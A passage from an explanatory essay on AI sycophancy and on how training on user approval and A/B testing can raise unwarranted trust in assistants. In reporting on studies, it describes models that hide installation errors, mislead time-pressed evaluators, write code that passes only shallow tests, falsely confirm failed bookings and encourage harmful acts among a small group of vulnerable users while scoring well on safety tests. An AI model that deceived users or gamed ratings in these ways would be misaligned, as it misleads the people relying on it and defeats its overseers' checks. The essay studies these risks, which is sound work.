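| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's capability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
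| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants' opinion of their own conduct changed more than their opinion of the adviser. When they wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% apologised or admitted fault if the adviser had disapproved of their conduct, compared with 50% if the adviser had endorsed it.

The extra trust was unwarranted. Cheng and colleagues assigned the chatbot's stance at random, so its approval was not evidence of who had behaved well, even in the live chats, where some participants may have been in the right.

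Agreement also links return visits to trust, because it increases both. Suppose versions of an assistant differ only in how often they take the user's side, and the live-chat effects grow in proportion to that frequency. The covariance between the likelihood of returning and trust in the assistant's capability is then 0.61 × 0.43, or about 0.26, times the variance in that frequency. A company that selected the versions people returned to would therefore raise trust without making any answer more accurate.

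### Agreement compared with neutrality

These effects may exaggerate the appeal of agreement, since people may simply have disliked the chatbot that disagreed with them. According to *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the same research, one chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The study had no neutral condition because, in practice, people often took neutral replies as approval.

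In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 391 people discussed a personal problem with either an agreeing assistant or a neutral one that presented several perspectives without taking sides. The agreeing assistant scored higher on recognising people's strengths, by 0.73 standard deviations, and on understanding and care, by 0.54. It also left people more certain about what to do next, by 0.39. But they rated its practical advice and new perspectives about the same as the neutral assistant's.

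The same work helps to explain why most people chose to continue with the agreeing assistant after trying all three. They tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. So people can prefer an agreeing assistant without thinking that its advice is better. Yet in a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, users of the agreeing assistant reported stronger intentions to act on its advice than users of the neutral one. These are only intentions, but they are closer to reliance than ratings of the conversation are.

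An ordinary chatbot may already be almost as agreeable as one designed to validate users' views. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by Hall and Hart, published in *Computers in Human Behavior*, in which 438 people each discussed a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. One validated their views, one challenged them, and one was a popular model with its default behaviour. People who talked to the validating chatbot enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt that they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one.

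The feeling of having learned is self-reported, and people may write more when challenged simply because they have to defend themselves. The result for the default chatbot matters more here because, if its ordinary behaviour already produces the effects of agreement, a company can benefit from them without deciding to add flattery.

People also tend to mistake agreement for impartiality. Rathje and colleagues had participants discuss divisive subjects such as gun control and abortion with chatbots that validated or challenged their opinions (Tech Policy Press, *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*). Participants saw the validating chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeing one as highly biased (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*). The mistake matters because, in the experiment where Cheng and colleagues varied the label on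 the reply, endorsement had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective.

### Warmth

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, tested whether training a model to sound warmer also changes the content of its answers. They took 3,667 exchanges from real conversations, rewrote each reply in a warmer style that kept its meaning, and used the results to train five models, ranging from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o. They then asked the original and warm versions of each model questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

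Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. When users stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the original models'. The gap grew to 12.1 points when users expressed an emotion as well as a false belief. Sadness had an especially large effect, with a gap of 11.9 points even when users stated no false belief.

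Several checks suggest that warmth itself caused the errors. Training two of the models on the same conversations in a cold style left their accuracy about the same or improved it. The warm models did almost as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model, whose knowledge score fell by 8.6 points. When Ibrahim and colleagues asked two models for warmth in a system prompt, without further training, errors also rose, though less consistently.

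No users took part in this research, so it can't show that people trusted the warm models more. Other evidence that warmth directly affects trust is weak. In one of their experiments on imagined quarrels, Cheng and colleagues gave some participants a reply in a warm, human-like style and others the same content in a neutral style. The warm style didn't significantly affect how people judged the quarrel, how they rated the reply or how much they wanted to return. Its only significant effect was that agreeing with participants raised their trust in the adviser's integrity less when the tone was warm.

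Users can also come to trust an assistant too much because it becomes less accurate while their trust stays the same. Suppose that users state a false belief in 100 questions, and that the original assistant gives 20 wrong answers. Given the average difference that Ibrahim and colleagues measured, a warm version would give 31. If users accept 90% of wrong answers from either version, they accept 18 from the original and about 28 from the warm one. A company that trained for warmth because people like to feel understood could therefore cause this harm even if warmth didn't make anyone trust the assistant more.

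### Confident and lengthy wording

People also judge an answer by how sure it sounds and how much explanation comes with it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues studied these cues in *What large language models know and what people think they know* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025). They asked people how likely a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions were to be correct, and compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it assigned to its answers.

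People who read the model's usual explanations overestimated its accuracy. They were also less able to tell right answers from wrong ones than if they had relied on the model's internal probabilities. Longer explanations made people more confident, although the answers were no more accurate. When the explanations were reworded to express doubt or certainty in line with the model's internal confidence, people estimated its accuracy better and spotted more of the wrong answers.

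The model's confidence was therefore a useful guide to its reliability, but its usual wording didn't convey that confidence. Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time on easy questions and 50% of the time on hard ones, and sounds equally sure on both. A user who expects 90% accuracy throughout is right about the easy questions but overestimates accuracy on the hard ones by 40 percentage points. Lowering the user's trust in every answer would reduce that error but make the user underestimate accuracy on the easy questions. Wording that reflected the model's confidence could help with both.

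Readers who take length as a sign of quality have a little evidence for doing so. Across the models that Ibrahim and colleagues tested, each additional 100 characters was associated with an error rate about 0.3 percentage points lower, a small difference.

Steyvers and colleagues measured people's confidence in the answers, which is close to stated trust, so their experiments don't show whether people liked the longer explanations or acted on them. The claim that selection favours longer explanations depends on separate evidence that raters or reward models favour length.

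### When flattery lowers trust

Some experiments have instead found that people trust a sycophantic assistant less. *Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024) asked 100 people three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Half had help from standard ChatGPT, and half from a version that always agreed with their first answer. They had to use the assistant for the first question and could ignore it for the other two. In the ChatGPT group, 47 of 50 people used the assistant and followed its answer every time, compared with 29 of 50 in the sycophantic group. Stated trust rose in the ChatGPT group and fell in the sycophantic one, by less than one point on a five-point scale.

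Carro concludes that sycophancy lowers trust whether or not people can check the answers, but the evidence that it does so when they can't is weak. Half of each group learned the correct answer after each question. In the sycophantic group, the fall in stated trust was statistically significant among those who learned the answers (p = 0.002) but not among those who did not (p = 0.26). With about 25 people in each half, the study could have missed a real effect, but the result also fits the simpler explanation that people lose trust when they discover errors. Carro also excluded 70 of the 170 people recruited, some because the sycophantic assistant had malfunctioned by giving accurate answers, and acknowledges that the assistant's agreement was highly exaggerated.

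Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, tested the effects of agreement and praise separately. They had 224 people discuss driverless cars with one of four chatbots. Two adapted their opinions to the user's, and two kept presenting both sides. In each pair, one chatbot complimented the user and the other kept a neutral tone.

| Tone | Adapts to the user's opinion | Keeps presenting both sides |
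|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

The table gives the chatbots' authenticity ratings on a seven-point scale. Agreement made the neutral chatbot seem more authentic and the complimentary one less authentic. Sun and Wang's analysis links higher authenticity to greater trust, so agreement could raise or lower trust depending on the chatbot's tone. In the group that received both praise and agreement, 26 people expressed scepticism, and one compared the chatbot to a "yes man". A man whose chatbot agreed in a neutral tone doubted that it did so because of its programming, and thought he had been making good points.

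The effect is modest and its statistical support is fairly weak (p = 0.033). Participants hardly noticed the difference in tone, rating the complimentary chatbots 4.97 for warmth and praise and the neutral ones 4.81. The topic was also a matter of opinion, so participants had no wrong answers to accept. Even so, the result contradicts the idea that obvious flattery is the main danger. People can discount praise they recognise as flattery, but they can mistake agreement without praise for an independent judgement that they are right.

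It also suggests that companies have an alternative to chatbots that agree with users. The chatbot that complimented people but kept presenting both sides seemed almost as authentic as the one that agreed with them without compliments, and several participants appreciated having their views acknowledged and then challenged.

### Why the same agreement can have opposite effects

Whether agreement is evidence that an adviser is accurate depends on what other kind of adviser the user thinks it might be. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the user is 80% sure of one. An adviser who is right 90% of the time will agree with the user 74% of the time, because both will be right 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9) and both will be wrong 2% of the time (0.2 × 0.1). An adviser who guesses will agree 50% of the time, and a yes-man will always agree.

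If the adviser agrees on five such questions in a row, a user who initially thought the adviser was equally likely to be good or a guesser should now be 88% sure that it is good. Given the same answers, a user who initially thought it was equally likely to be good or a yes-man should be only 18% sure. Lavish praise may lower trust by reminding users that the adviser could be a yes-man.

How much agreement should raise a user's trust also depends on how confident the user already is. Someone with no idea which of two answers is right learns nothing about an adviser's competence from agreement, because a good adviser and a guesser would both agree half the time. Someone who blindly guesses the month of Napoleon's death will be right only one time in twelve, so a good adviser would rarely agree, and agreement is a reason for suspicion. But people in a quarrel with a partner often start out convinced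 that they are right, so agreement seems to show that the adviser has understood the situation.

On this account, flattery should raise trust most when people hold firm opinions, can't check the answer and don't suspect that the assistant agrees with everyone. It should lower trust when they are guessing, discover the assistant's errors or notice the flattery. This explanation fits the results, but it was devised after them, and the experiments differ in other ways. Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with condemnation, while Carro compared an agreeing assistant with an ordinary one that could supply the right answer.

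### Influence without trust

People may keep using an assistant's answers even when they say they distrust it. In Carro's sycophantic group, 16 of the people who never learned the correct answers followed the assistant on all three questions, and 15 of those 16 said its responses were not reliable or accurate. It is hard to tell how much they relied on it, because it always agreed with their first answers. Some may have ignored it and kept those answers, which would also count as following it.

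In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, an AI wrote all the replies, but some were labelled as written by a person. Participants who believed they were reading an AI's reply had less trust in its capability (by 0.56 points) and integrity (by 1.09 points). They also rated its quality lower and were less inclined to return. But the label made no significant difference to how much an endorsing reply convinced them that they were in the right or reduced their willingness to make amends. A company that labelled its assistant's replies as AI-written could therefore see trust scores fall while the assistant's flattery swayed people as much as before.

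## Training models on user ratings and reactions

A company can train a model on approval from paid raters or from the product's users. User reactions cost almost nothing to collect and are far more numerous than paid ratings. They may also be better evidence of what users want. In the Meta paper *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that paid experts who follow researchers' guidelines may not share ordinary users' priorities.

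Training on users' reactions can turn RLHF into a loop. The company trains the reward model on these reactions instead of raters' comparisons, then releases a chatbot trained on the reward model's scores. That chatbot's users produce new reactions, which can train the next reward model. What the chatbot learns depends on which users react and on what they can see when they do.

### Chai's chatbots and the length of conversations

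An early public account of such training comes from Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to make these chatbots more engaging without paying people to rank replies. The researchers labelled replies using what users did in 50 million partial conversations. One label counted a reply as good if the user kept sending messages after it, and another if the user didn't press the button that generates a different reply.

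Irvine and colleagues trained small reward models to predict these labels, then used them to pick the best of four candidate replies to each message (best-of-N selection). The chatbot was an open model with 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on novels. The best reward models made conversations up to 70% longer. In a separate test, the researchers followed groups of new users for 30 days. The table compares the chatbot using each of three reward models with the same chatbot without one.

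| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Replies regenerated | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't regenerate the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10% of users had stayed for 30 days without a reward model, about 13% would have stayed when the best one was used. The reward model that predicted continuation lengthened conversations most but improved retention least. Engagement and retention are therefore different targets, even in an entertainment app, where one might expect them to rise together.

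Explicit ratings were less useful than behaviour. The app asked users to rate 5% of replies, and 84% of the ratings were the maximum of four stars, so the few lower ratings carried most of the information. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings had no measurable effect on conversation length, while one that predicted ratings of three stars or more raised it by about 10%.

Irvine and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, which matters little in a chat with a fictional character, so their results don't bear directly on misplaced trust. The results do show that a company can train a model on users' approval without asking users for their opinions. The researchers also planned a "data fly-wheel", in which they would use the latest conversations to retrain the chatbot and the reward model in turn.

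### Why Meta chose hearts

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold an answer to attach a heart. Han and colleagues considered hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down as training signals and checked how each related to retention, defined as being active 8 to 14 days after a user's first day. After adjusting for other differences between users, such as the number of prompts sent on the first day, they found that a heart ratio 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of retention. The same difference in the thumbs-up ratio was associated with 5% higher odds, and in the thumbs-down ratio with 7% lower odds.

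The relationship is weak. Odds are the chance of staying divided by the chance of leaving, so 8% higher odds would raise a 50% chance of staying to about 52%. It is also a correlation across users, not versions of the chatbot, so a version that gets more hearts won't necessarily keep more users.

Hearts were also useful because their meaning was clear and Meta had enough of them, even though only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received one. They were especially common in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and people often gave them at the end of a pleasant exchange.

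Han and colleagues trained the reward model on a million examples, labelling a message 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it did not. They raised the share of messages with hearts to 10% so that the model had enough of them to learn from. A zero could mean that the user disliked the answer, liked it without saying so, or didn't know that hearts existed. Users supply one positive example for each heart they give, so those who never give hearts contribute only zeros, even if some of the answers were much better than others.

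The reward model predicted hearts well. Given one message with a heart and one without, it scored the first higher about 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts during live tests. Neither result measures benefit to users. Han and colleagues found that the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style. It also sometimes gave lower scores to proper refusals of harmful requests, because people rarely give a heart to a refusal.

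### What more weight on hearts did

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three used rewards for helpfulness and safety, weighted 0.7 and 0.3, both learned from expert annotators. The weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

| Measure | Hearts weight 0 | Hearts weight 0.1 | Hearts weight 0.3 |
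|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts in live use, relative to the first version | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Because hearts are so rare, a few extra reactions make a large relative gain. A million prompts brought roughly 1,000 hearts when hearts had no weight in training, 1,097 with a weight of 0.1 and 1,280 with a weight of 0.3. The smaller gain is barely statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent and one person may send many. The 28% gain is much more certain.

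The size of the losses is harder to judge. Helpfulness fell by about 16% in the version with the most weight on hearts, but that score comes from another reward model and has arbitrary units. Safety violations rose by about 1.3 percentage points in both versions trained on hearts. Han and colleagues consider some trade-off unavoidable when training has a fixed budget, because effort put into one reward is not available for the others.

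The clearest change was in tone. Answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, though their average length hardly changed. Heart reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

The chatbot also began to say goodbye too often. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people tend to give hearts when they leave. The versions trained on hearts produced more farewells, such as "Bye! Sending Love!", and ended about half as many answers with a follow-up question. With the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to people who were still talking, mostly when their messages were unclear. This is causal Goodhart, because a warm farewell is a result of a happy conversation, not a cause of it.

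The signal was chosen for its link with retention, but training on it produced a chatbot that keeps ending conversations. This shows that training on one proxy can work against another. The results for the three versions don't cover retention or factual accuracy, so it isn't known whether the extra hearts brought more people back, or whether users of the more cheerful versions believed more wrong answers. The change in tone gives some reason for concern, because Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warm raised their error rates.

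### Errors that users never discover

Another round of feedback and training might have fixed the farewells. If they annoyed people, users would have given them fewer hearts, and a reward model trained on the new conversations would have scored them lower. But further rounds can correct only the faults that users notice, because an undiscovered error can't lower the rating. Even an error discovered months later may not lower it, since the user may never go back to remove the heart.

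Training on user ratings can make errors harder to notice without making them rarer. Suppose one version of an assistant makes 100 errors, of which users notice 60, and another makes 120, of which they notice 30. If users mark down only the errors they notice, the second version gets higher ratings, so training favours it.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, put this problem into mathematical form. Their first illustration is ChatGPT, whose users rate its answers without seeing the web pages it has read. Let s stand for everything that happened, including such hidden steps, and let G(s) be its true value to the user. The user sees only part of it, o, and judges by averaging over the possibilities:

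perceived value of o = sum over all s of B(s | o) × G(s)

Here B(s | o) is the probability the user assigns to s after seeing o. Lang and colleagues prove that if each s always produces the same o, standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns the perceived value instead of the true one. Two outcomes that look the same to the user receive the same reward, even if one is a success and the other a failure.

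One of their examples is an assistant that installs software for a user who sees only a log. The assistant can add an instruction that hides error messages. Suppose the installation works half the time and success is worth 6 to the user. A reported failure is worth −2, and a hidden failure is worth −4 because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. Honest reporting is then worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 2 = 2 on average, and hiding errors is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 1.

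The user's ratings can reverse that order. An empty log might mean that the assistant hid a failure, or that it never tried to install the program, an outcome worth 0. A user who thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure values the empty log at 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4. Hiding errors then scores 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 2.8, compared with 2 for honesty, so training favours hiding them. Honesty scores higher only if the user thinks the chance of a hidden failure is above 50%.

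Suspicious users create a different problem. In another of the paper's examples, an assistant installs a program correctly, but the user doubts it because a successful installation leaves nothing in the log. The assistant may then learn to fill the log with details the user would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and they call hiding failures deceptive inflation, though neither requires intent. Their main theorem is that if RLHF settles on behaviour that looks best but isn't, and the truly best behaviour doesn't look best, then the behaviour RLHF settles on must show at least one of these two faults.

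The theory assumes that people's choices follow a simple formula. Lang and colleagues admit this is false, but expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad. The theory also depends on users not knowing how the assistant generally behaves. If they knew its exact habits and reasoned perfectly, their average rating would be right even if they observed nothing. Few users know an assistant's error rate on the kind of question they are asking, so this offers little protection in practice.

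### Evaluators who run out of time

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that seemed to show this effect in people. The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They then asked people to judge whether the outputs were correct, allowing three minutes for each story question and ten for each program. For the story questions, they used two reward models, one trained on general preferences between chatbots and one trained on judgements of similar answers.

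After training, people judged more outputs to be correct, although the models were barely more accurate. Approval rose by 9.4 percentage points on the story questions with the general reward model, by 6.0 with the specific one and by 14.3 in programming. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, Wen and colleagues found that the share of answers people accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2% with the general reward model, from 41.0% to 65.1% with the specific one, and from 29.6% to 47.9% in programming.

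The evaluators put in at least as much effort with the trained model as with the original. They used the full three minutes on the story questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. But the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the simple tests that the evaluators wrote. Training had rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, so the model had learned to write programs that pass the kind of check a busy person makes.

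Later work casts doubt on how far this applies to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words) to fewer than 500. They estimated that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model, which scored the answers during training, was given none of the story and so couldn't recognise a correct answer.

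Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full story, used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. It didn't fall as the reward rose, whereas it had fallen when they reran the original set-up. They redid only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators.

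Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They point out that popular training software often cuts long texts short. They also say they deliberately withheld the story from the specific reward model, because people with little time can't check a long document. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper mentioned neither feature and presented its set-up as normal practice.

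The critics have the better case on that last point. A developer who wanted correct answers would not knowingly train a model on questions the model had no way to answer, so the original figures are a poor guide to what standard training does. But users do face the situation described in the reply. Someone who asks for a summary of a contract they haven't read has no more information about its contents than that reward model had about the story. The two sets of results fit the idea that training on approval improves accuracy when the judge can check the answer and persuasiveness when the judge can't, but they don't prove it, because the experiments also used different language models.

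The critics don't dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in live products trained on feedback from users rather than paid annotators. For instance, OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025.

### Approval in real conversations

Anthropic has studied how users rate conversations that may mislead them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI classifiers to assess 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential". This is the risk that a conversation will give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over personal decisions. The risk of false beliefs, labelled "reality distortion" in the study, is the closest to misplaced trust.

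Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any form appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those on software development. False beliefs arose mainly because Claude endorsed what users already thought, and seldom because it made something up.

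In 0.048% of conversations, there were signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief. In 0.018%, there were signs that a user had followed Claude's guidance against their own values, such as by sending a message Claude had drafted and regretting it. Sharma and colleagues consider these figures lower limits, because the classifiers processed one conversation at a time and many people never return to report what happened.

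The study measured approval using a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Approval was also above average where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but it was well below average where they had acted in ways they seemed to regret. Most of the users with false beliefs still held them at the end of the conversation, so they had no reason to complain.

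Ratings that reflect only the harm users have discovered would produce that contrast, but the method exaggerates the difference. The classifiers identified false beliefs partly from remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", and regretted actions partly from complaints. Users who thank an assistant are likely to rate it well, unlike those who blame it. The higher approval of conversations with disempowerment potential is less affected by this problem, because the classifiers could identify that potential without such remarks.

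The link between validation and higher ratings is still only a correlation. The ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated more careful answers. Differences between subjects don't seem to explain the link, because Sharma and colleagues found similar patterns in all of them. The laboratory experiments in which people preferred agreeable replies make it more plausible that the validation itself accounted for some of the approval.

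The people who give feedback may also change over time. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential grew between late 2024 and late 2025, and Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause. They suggest, as one possibility, that fewer people send complaints as models make fewer obvious mistakes, so emotional conversations make up more of the feedback. If so, a company that trained on all its ratings would gradually give these conversations more influence, even if they were no more common in the product than before.

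### A reward model that did not share the tilt

High approval of misleading conversations does harm through training only if the reward model also learns to prefer them. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 360 invented prompts, chosen because they tended to draw out disempowering answers. For each prompt, they generated 32 answers with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and picked the best using a standard reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The share of disempowering answers among those picked changed little as the number of candidates rose to 32.

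This is evidence against the simplest version of the worry. If the reward model had shared the preference in the thumbs ratings, stronger selection should have produced clearly more disempowering answers. A company can build a reward model on broader criteria than user approval, and Anthropic's seems to reflect little of that preference. But it didn't correct the problem, since it sometimes ranked a disempowering answer over a better one.

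The test has its own weaknesses. The prompts weren't typical of real use, and the AI grader sometimes classified answers differently when there was no apparent difference between them. A flat average could also hide increases on some prompts and decreases on others, the pattern Shapira and colleagues found for agreement with users' mistakes.

### Simulated users and a vulnerable minority

Running the whole loop on real people to measure its harm would be expensive and possibly unethical. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran it on simulated users in four settings. Other language models played the users and rated the answers of a Llama chatbot with 8 billion parameters. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot to produce more answers like the highly rated ones and fewer like the poorly rated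 ones, then collected new ratings.

| Setting | What the simulated user does | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewards support for it | To encourage the user |
| Booking | Asks for a booking, but can't see that the booking tool has failed | To report a successful booking, or to talk the user out of the trip |
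| Advice | Is unsure about a harmful act, and gives better ratings after a good experience of it | To leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The chatbot had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all cases, apart from some in the advice setting. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The false booking confirmations are an example of an error that users did not discover. Simulated users tended to rate the chatbot lower when it admitted the failure and higher when it claimed success, and the conversation ended before they could find out that they had no ticket.

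Most people would not reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues then reduced the share of users who did. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it to those users while advising everyone else properly.

A small minority of users can train a chatbot to give harmful encouragement because it can respond differently to different people. Suppose this encouragement earns +1 from the vulnerable 2% of users and −1 from everyone else. If the chatbot had to treat everyone alike, giving it would lose 0.96 points on average, so training would suppress it. But if the chatbot can recognise the 2% from what they write, it can encourage only them, gaining a point from each without losing any elsewhere. The covariance theorem for training on a reward applies to each prompt separately, so the majority's negative ratings don't protect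 people whose prompts reveal that they are vulnerable.

Ordinary checks would probably miss this. The chatbot's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not change after training in which 2% of users were vulnerable. A reviewer who read a random sample of conversations would find nearly all of them fine.

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harm, with mixed results. They first added general safety examples to the training, up to 75% of the data. This did little to reduce harmful encouragement in the therapy setting, but it improved scores on the safety tests, so the chatbot looked safer than it was. They then used another language model to remove harmful conversations before each round of training, which reduced the harm in several cases. But in the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to put people off travelling, for instance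 by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. This also avoided a bad rating, and the filter was less likely to catch it.

Simulations show that if some users reward harmful answers and their messages distinguish them from other users, an ordinary training method can teach a chatbot to identify them and exploit their weakness, even if nobody planned it. Williams and colleagues found this effect in more than one model, including Google's Gemma models with up to 27 billion parameters. It occurred even when the researchers didn't tell the chatbot outright that the vulnerable users were gullible.

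The simulation can't show how many real people would reward harm, because the researchers' instructions made the simulated users do so. Williams and colleagues accept that these ratings don't represent users in general and call the advice setting unrealistic. They argue only that a small minority of real people might plausibly give such ratings. The simulated users also never faced the consequences, whereas a real traveller left without a ticket might complain or switch to a competitor. The chatbot was rewarded mainly for users' approval, while Meta gave its helpfulness and safety rewards far more weight than heart reactions.

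Real feedback is also much scarcer. If 2% of Meta AI's users were vulnerable and gave hearts as rarely as everyone else, they would give about 20 hearts in every million messages, which may be too few for a reward model to learn from. But a popular chatbot handles many millions of messages, and vulnerable users may react more often than others. Meta's hearts clustered in emotional conversations, and Anthropic found more disempowerment potential in conversations where users showed signs of vulnerability or attachment to the AI. The people most at risk could therefore influence the training data out of proportion to their number.

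## Choosing prompts and interface features by experiment

A company can change how much people trust its assistant without retraining the model. A team can rewrite the system prompt, give the assistant a new persona, shorten a warning, add a closing question or move a button. The team tries the change on a random group of users, keeps whichever version scores better and starts the next test from that version.

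This cycle is much faster than training. A new system prompt can go live the same day, which is why OpenAI changed the prompt first when it had to tone down GPT-4o in April 2025. Large online services often run dozens of tests at once, and Google once tested 41 shades of blue because a team couldn't choose between two. Teams working at that pace can choose the version that performs best without knowing why it does.

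### Changes too small to fail a review

Suppose a company checks for misplaced trust before each release. It takes 2,000 wrong answers from the old version and 2,000 from the new one, and measures what share of them users caught. Users of the original version catch 50%. With samples of this size, chance alone often produces differences of up to 3 percentage points, so the company blocks a change only if the catch rate falls by more than that. A change that lowers the catch rate by 1 point will pass about nine times in ten. After 20 releases that each lower the rate by 1 point, users catch only 30% of errors. The tests miss this decline because each compares a new version only with the one before it. A comparison with the original would have shown a fall of 20 points, far too large to be due to chance.

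Safeguards can also overlap, so that removing one seems to do little harm. Suppose a disclaimer, a hesitant tone and a link to a source each independently prompt 60% of users to check a doubtful answer, and nobody checks without a prompt. With all three in place, 94% of users check. Removing one lowers this to 84%, removing a second to 60%, and removing the last to zero. Finding little harm from the first removal is therefore weak evidence that later removals are safe.

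### How a test can find a trick that nobody designed

A dark pattern, or deceptive design, is an interface that leads people into choices that benefit the company and that they would not otherwise make. Some are deliberate, such as a countdown timer for an offer that never expires. The people who build them can use A/B testing to find out which wording or timing works best.

Testing can also produce a deceptive design even when everyone means well. Suppose a designer shrinks the "Sponsored" label on search advertisements to make the page tidier, and clicks on the advertisements rise. Some of the extra clicks come from people who mistook an advertisement for a search result, but all clicks count equally, so the test favours the smaller label. In 2020, Google changed its labels, making advertisements hard to tell from other results, and reversed the change after complaints.

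A common remedy is to also track a slower measure, such as retention, because people who feel tricked may leave. This works better for advertisements than for answers, because someone who clicks on a disguised advertisement soon lands on a shop's website and can tell it was an advertisement.

### Medical disclaimers

Chatbots' answers used to include fairly frequent reminders that they were not doctors. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 common medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, asking each three times. They counted a disclaimer only if the answer included an explicit statement that the model was not qualified to give medical advice, and did not count a suggestion to see a doctor.

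Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from 2022, 12.4% from 2023, 7.5% from 2024 and 0.97% from 2025. The trend is less smooth than these averages. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash gave disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers, so most of the other models that year must have given almost none. Successive versions of GPT-4o are more directly comparable. When asked about mammogram images, the May 2024 version included a disclaimer 11.7% of the time, the August version 1.7% and the November version never.

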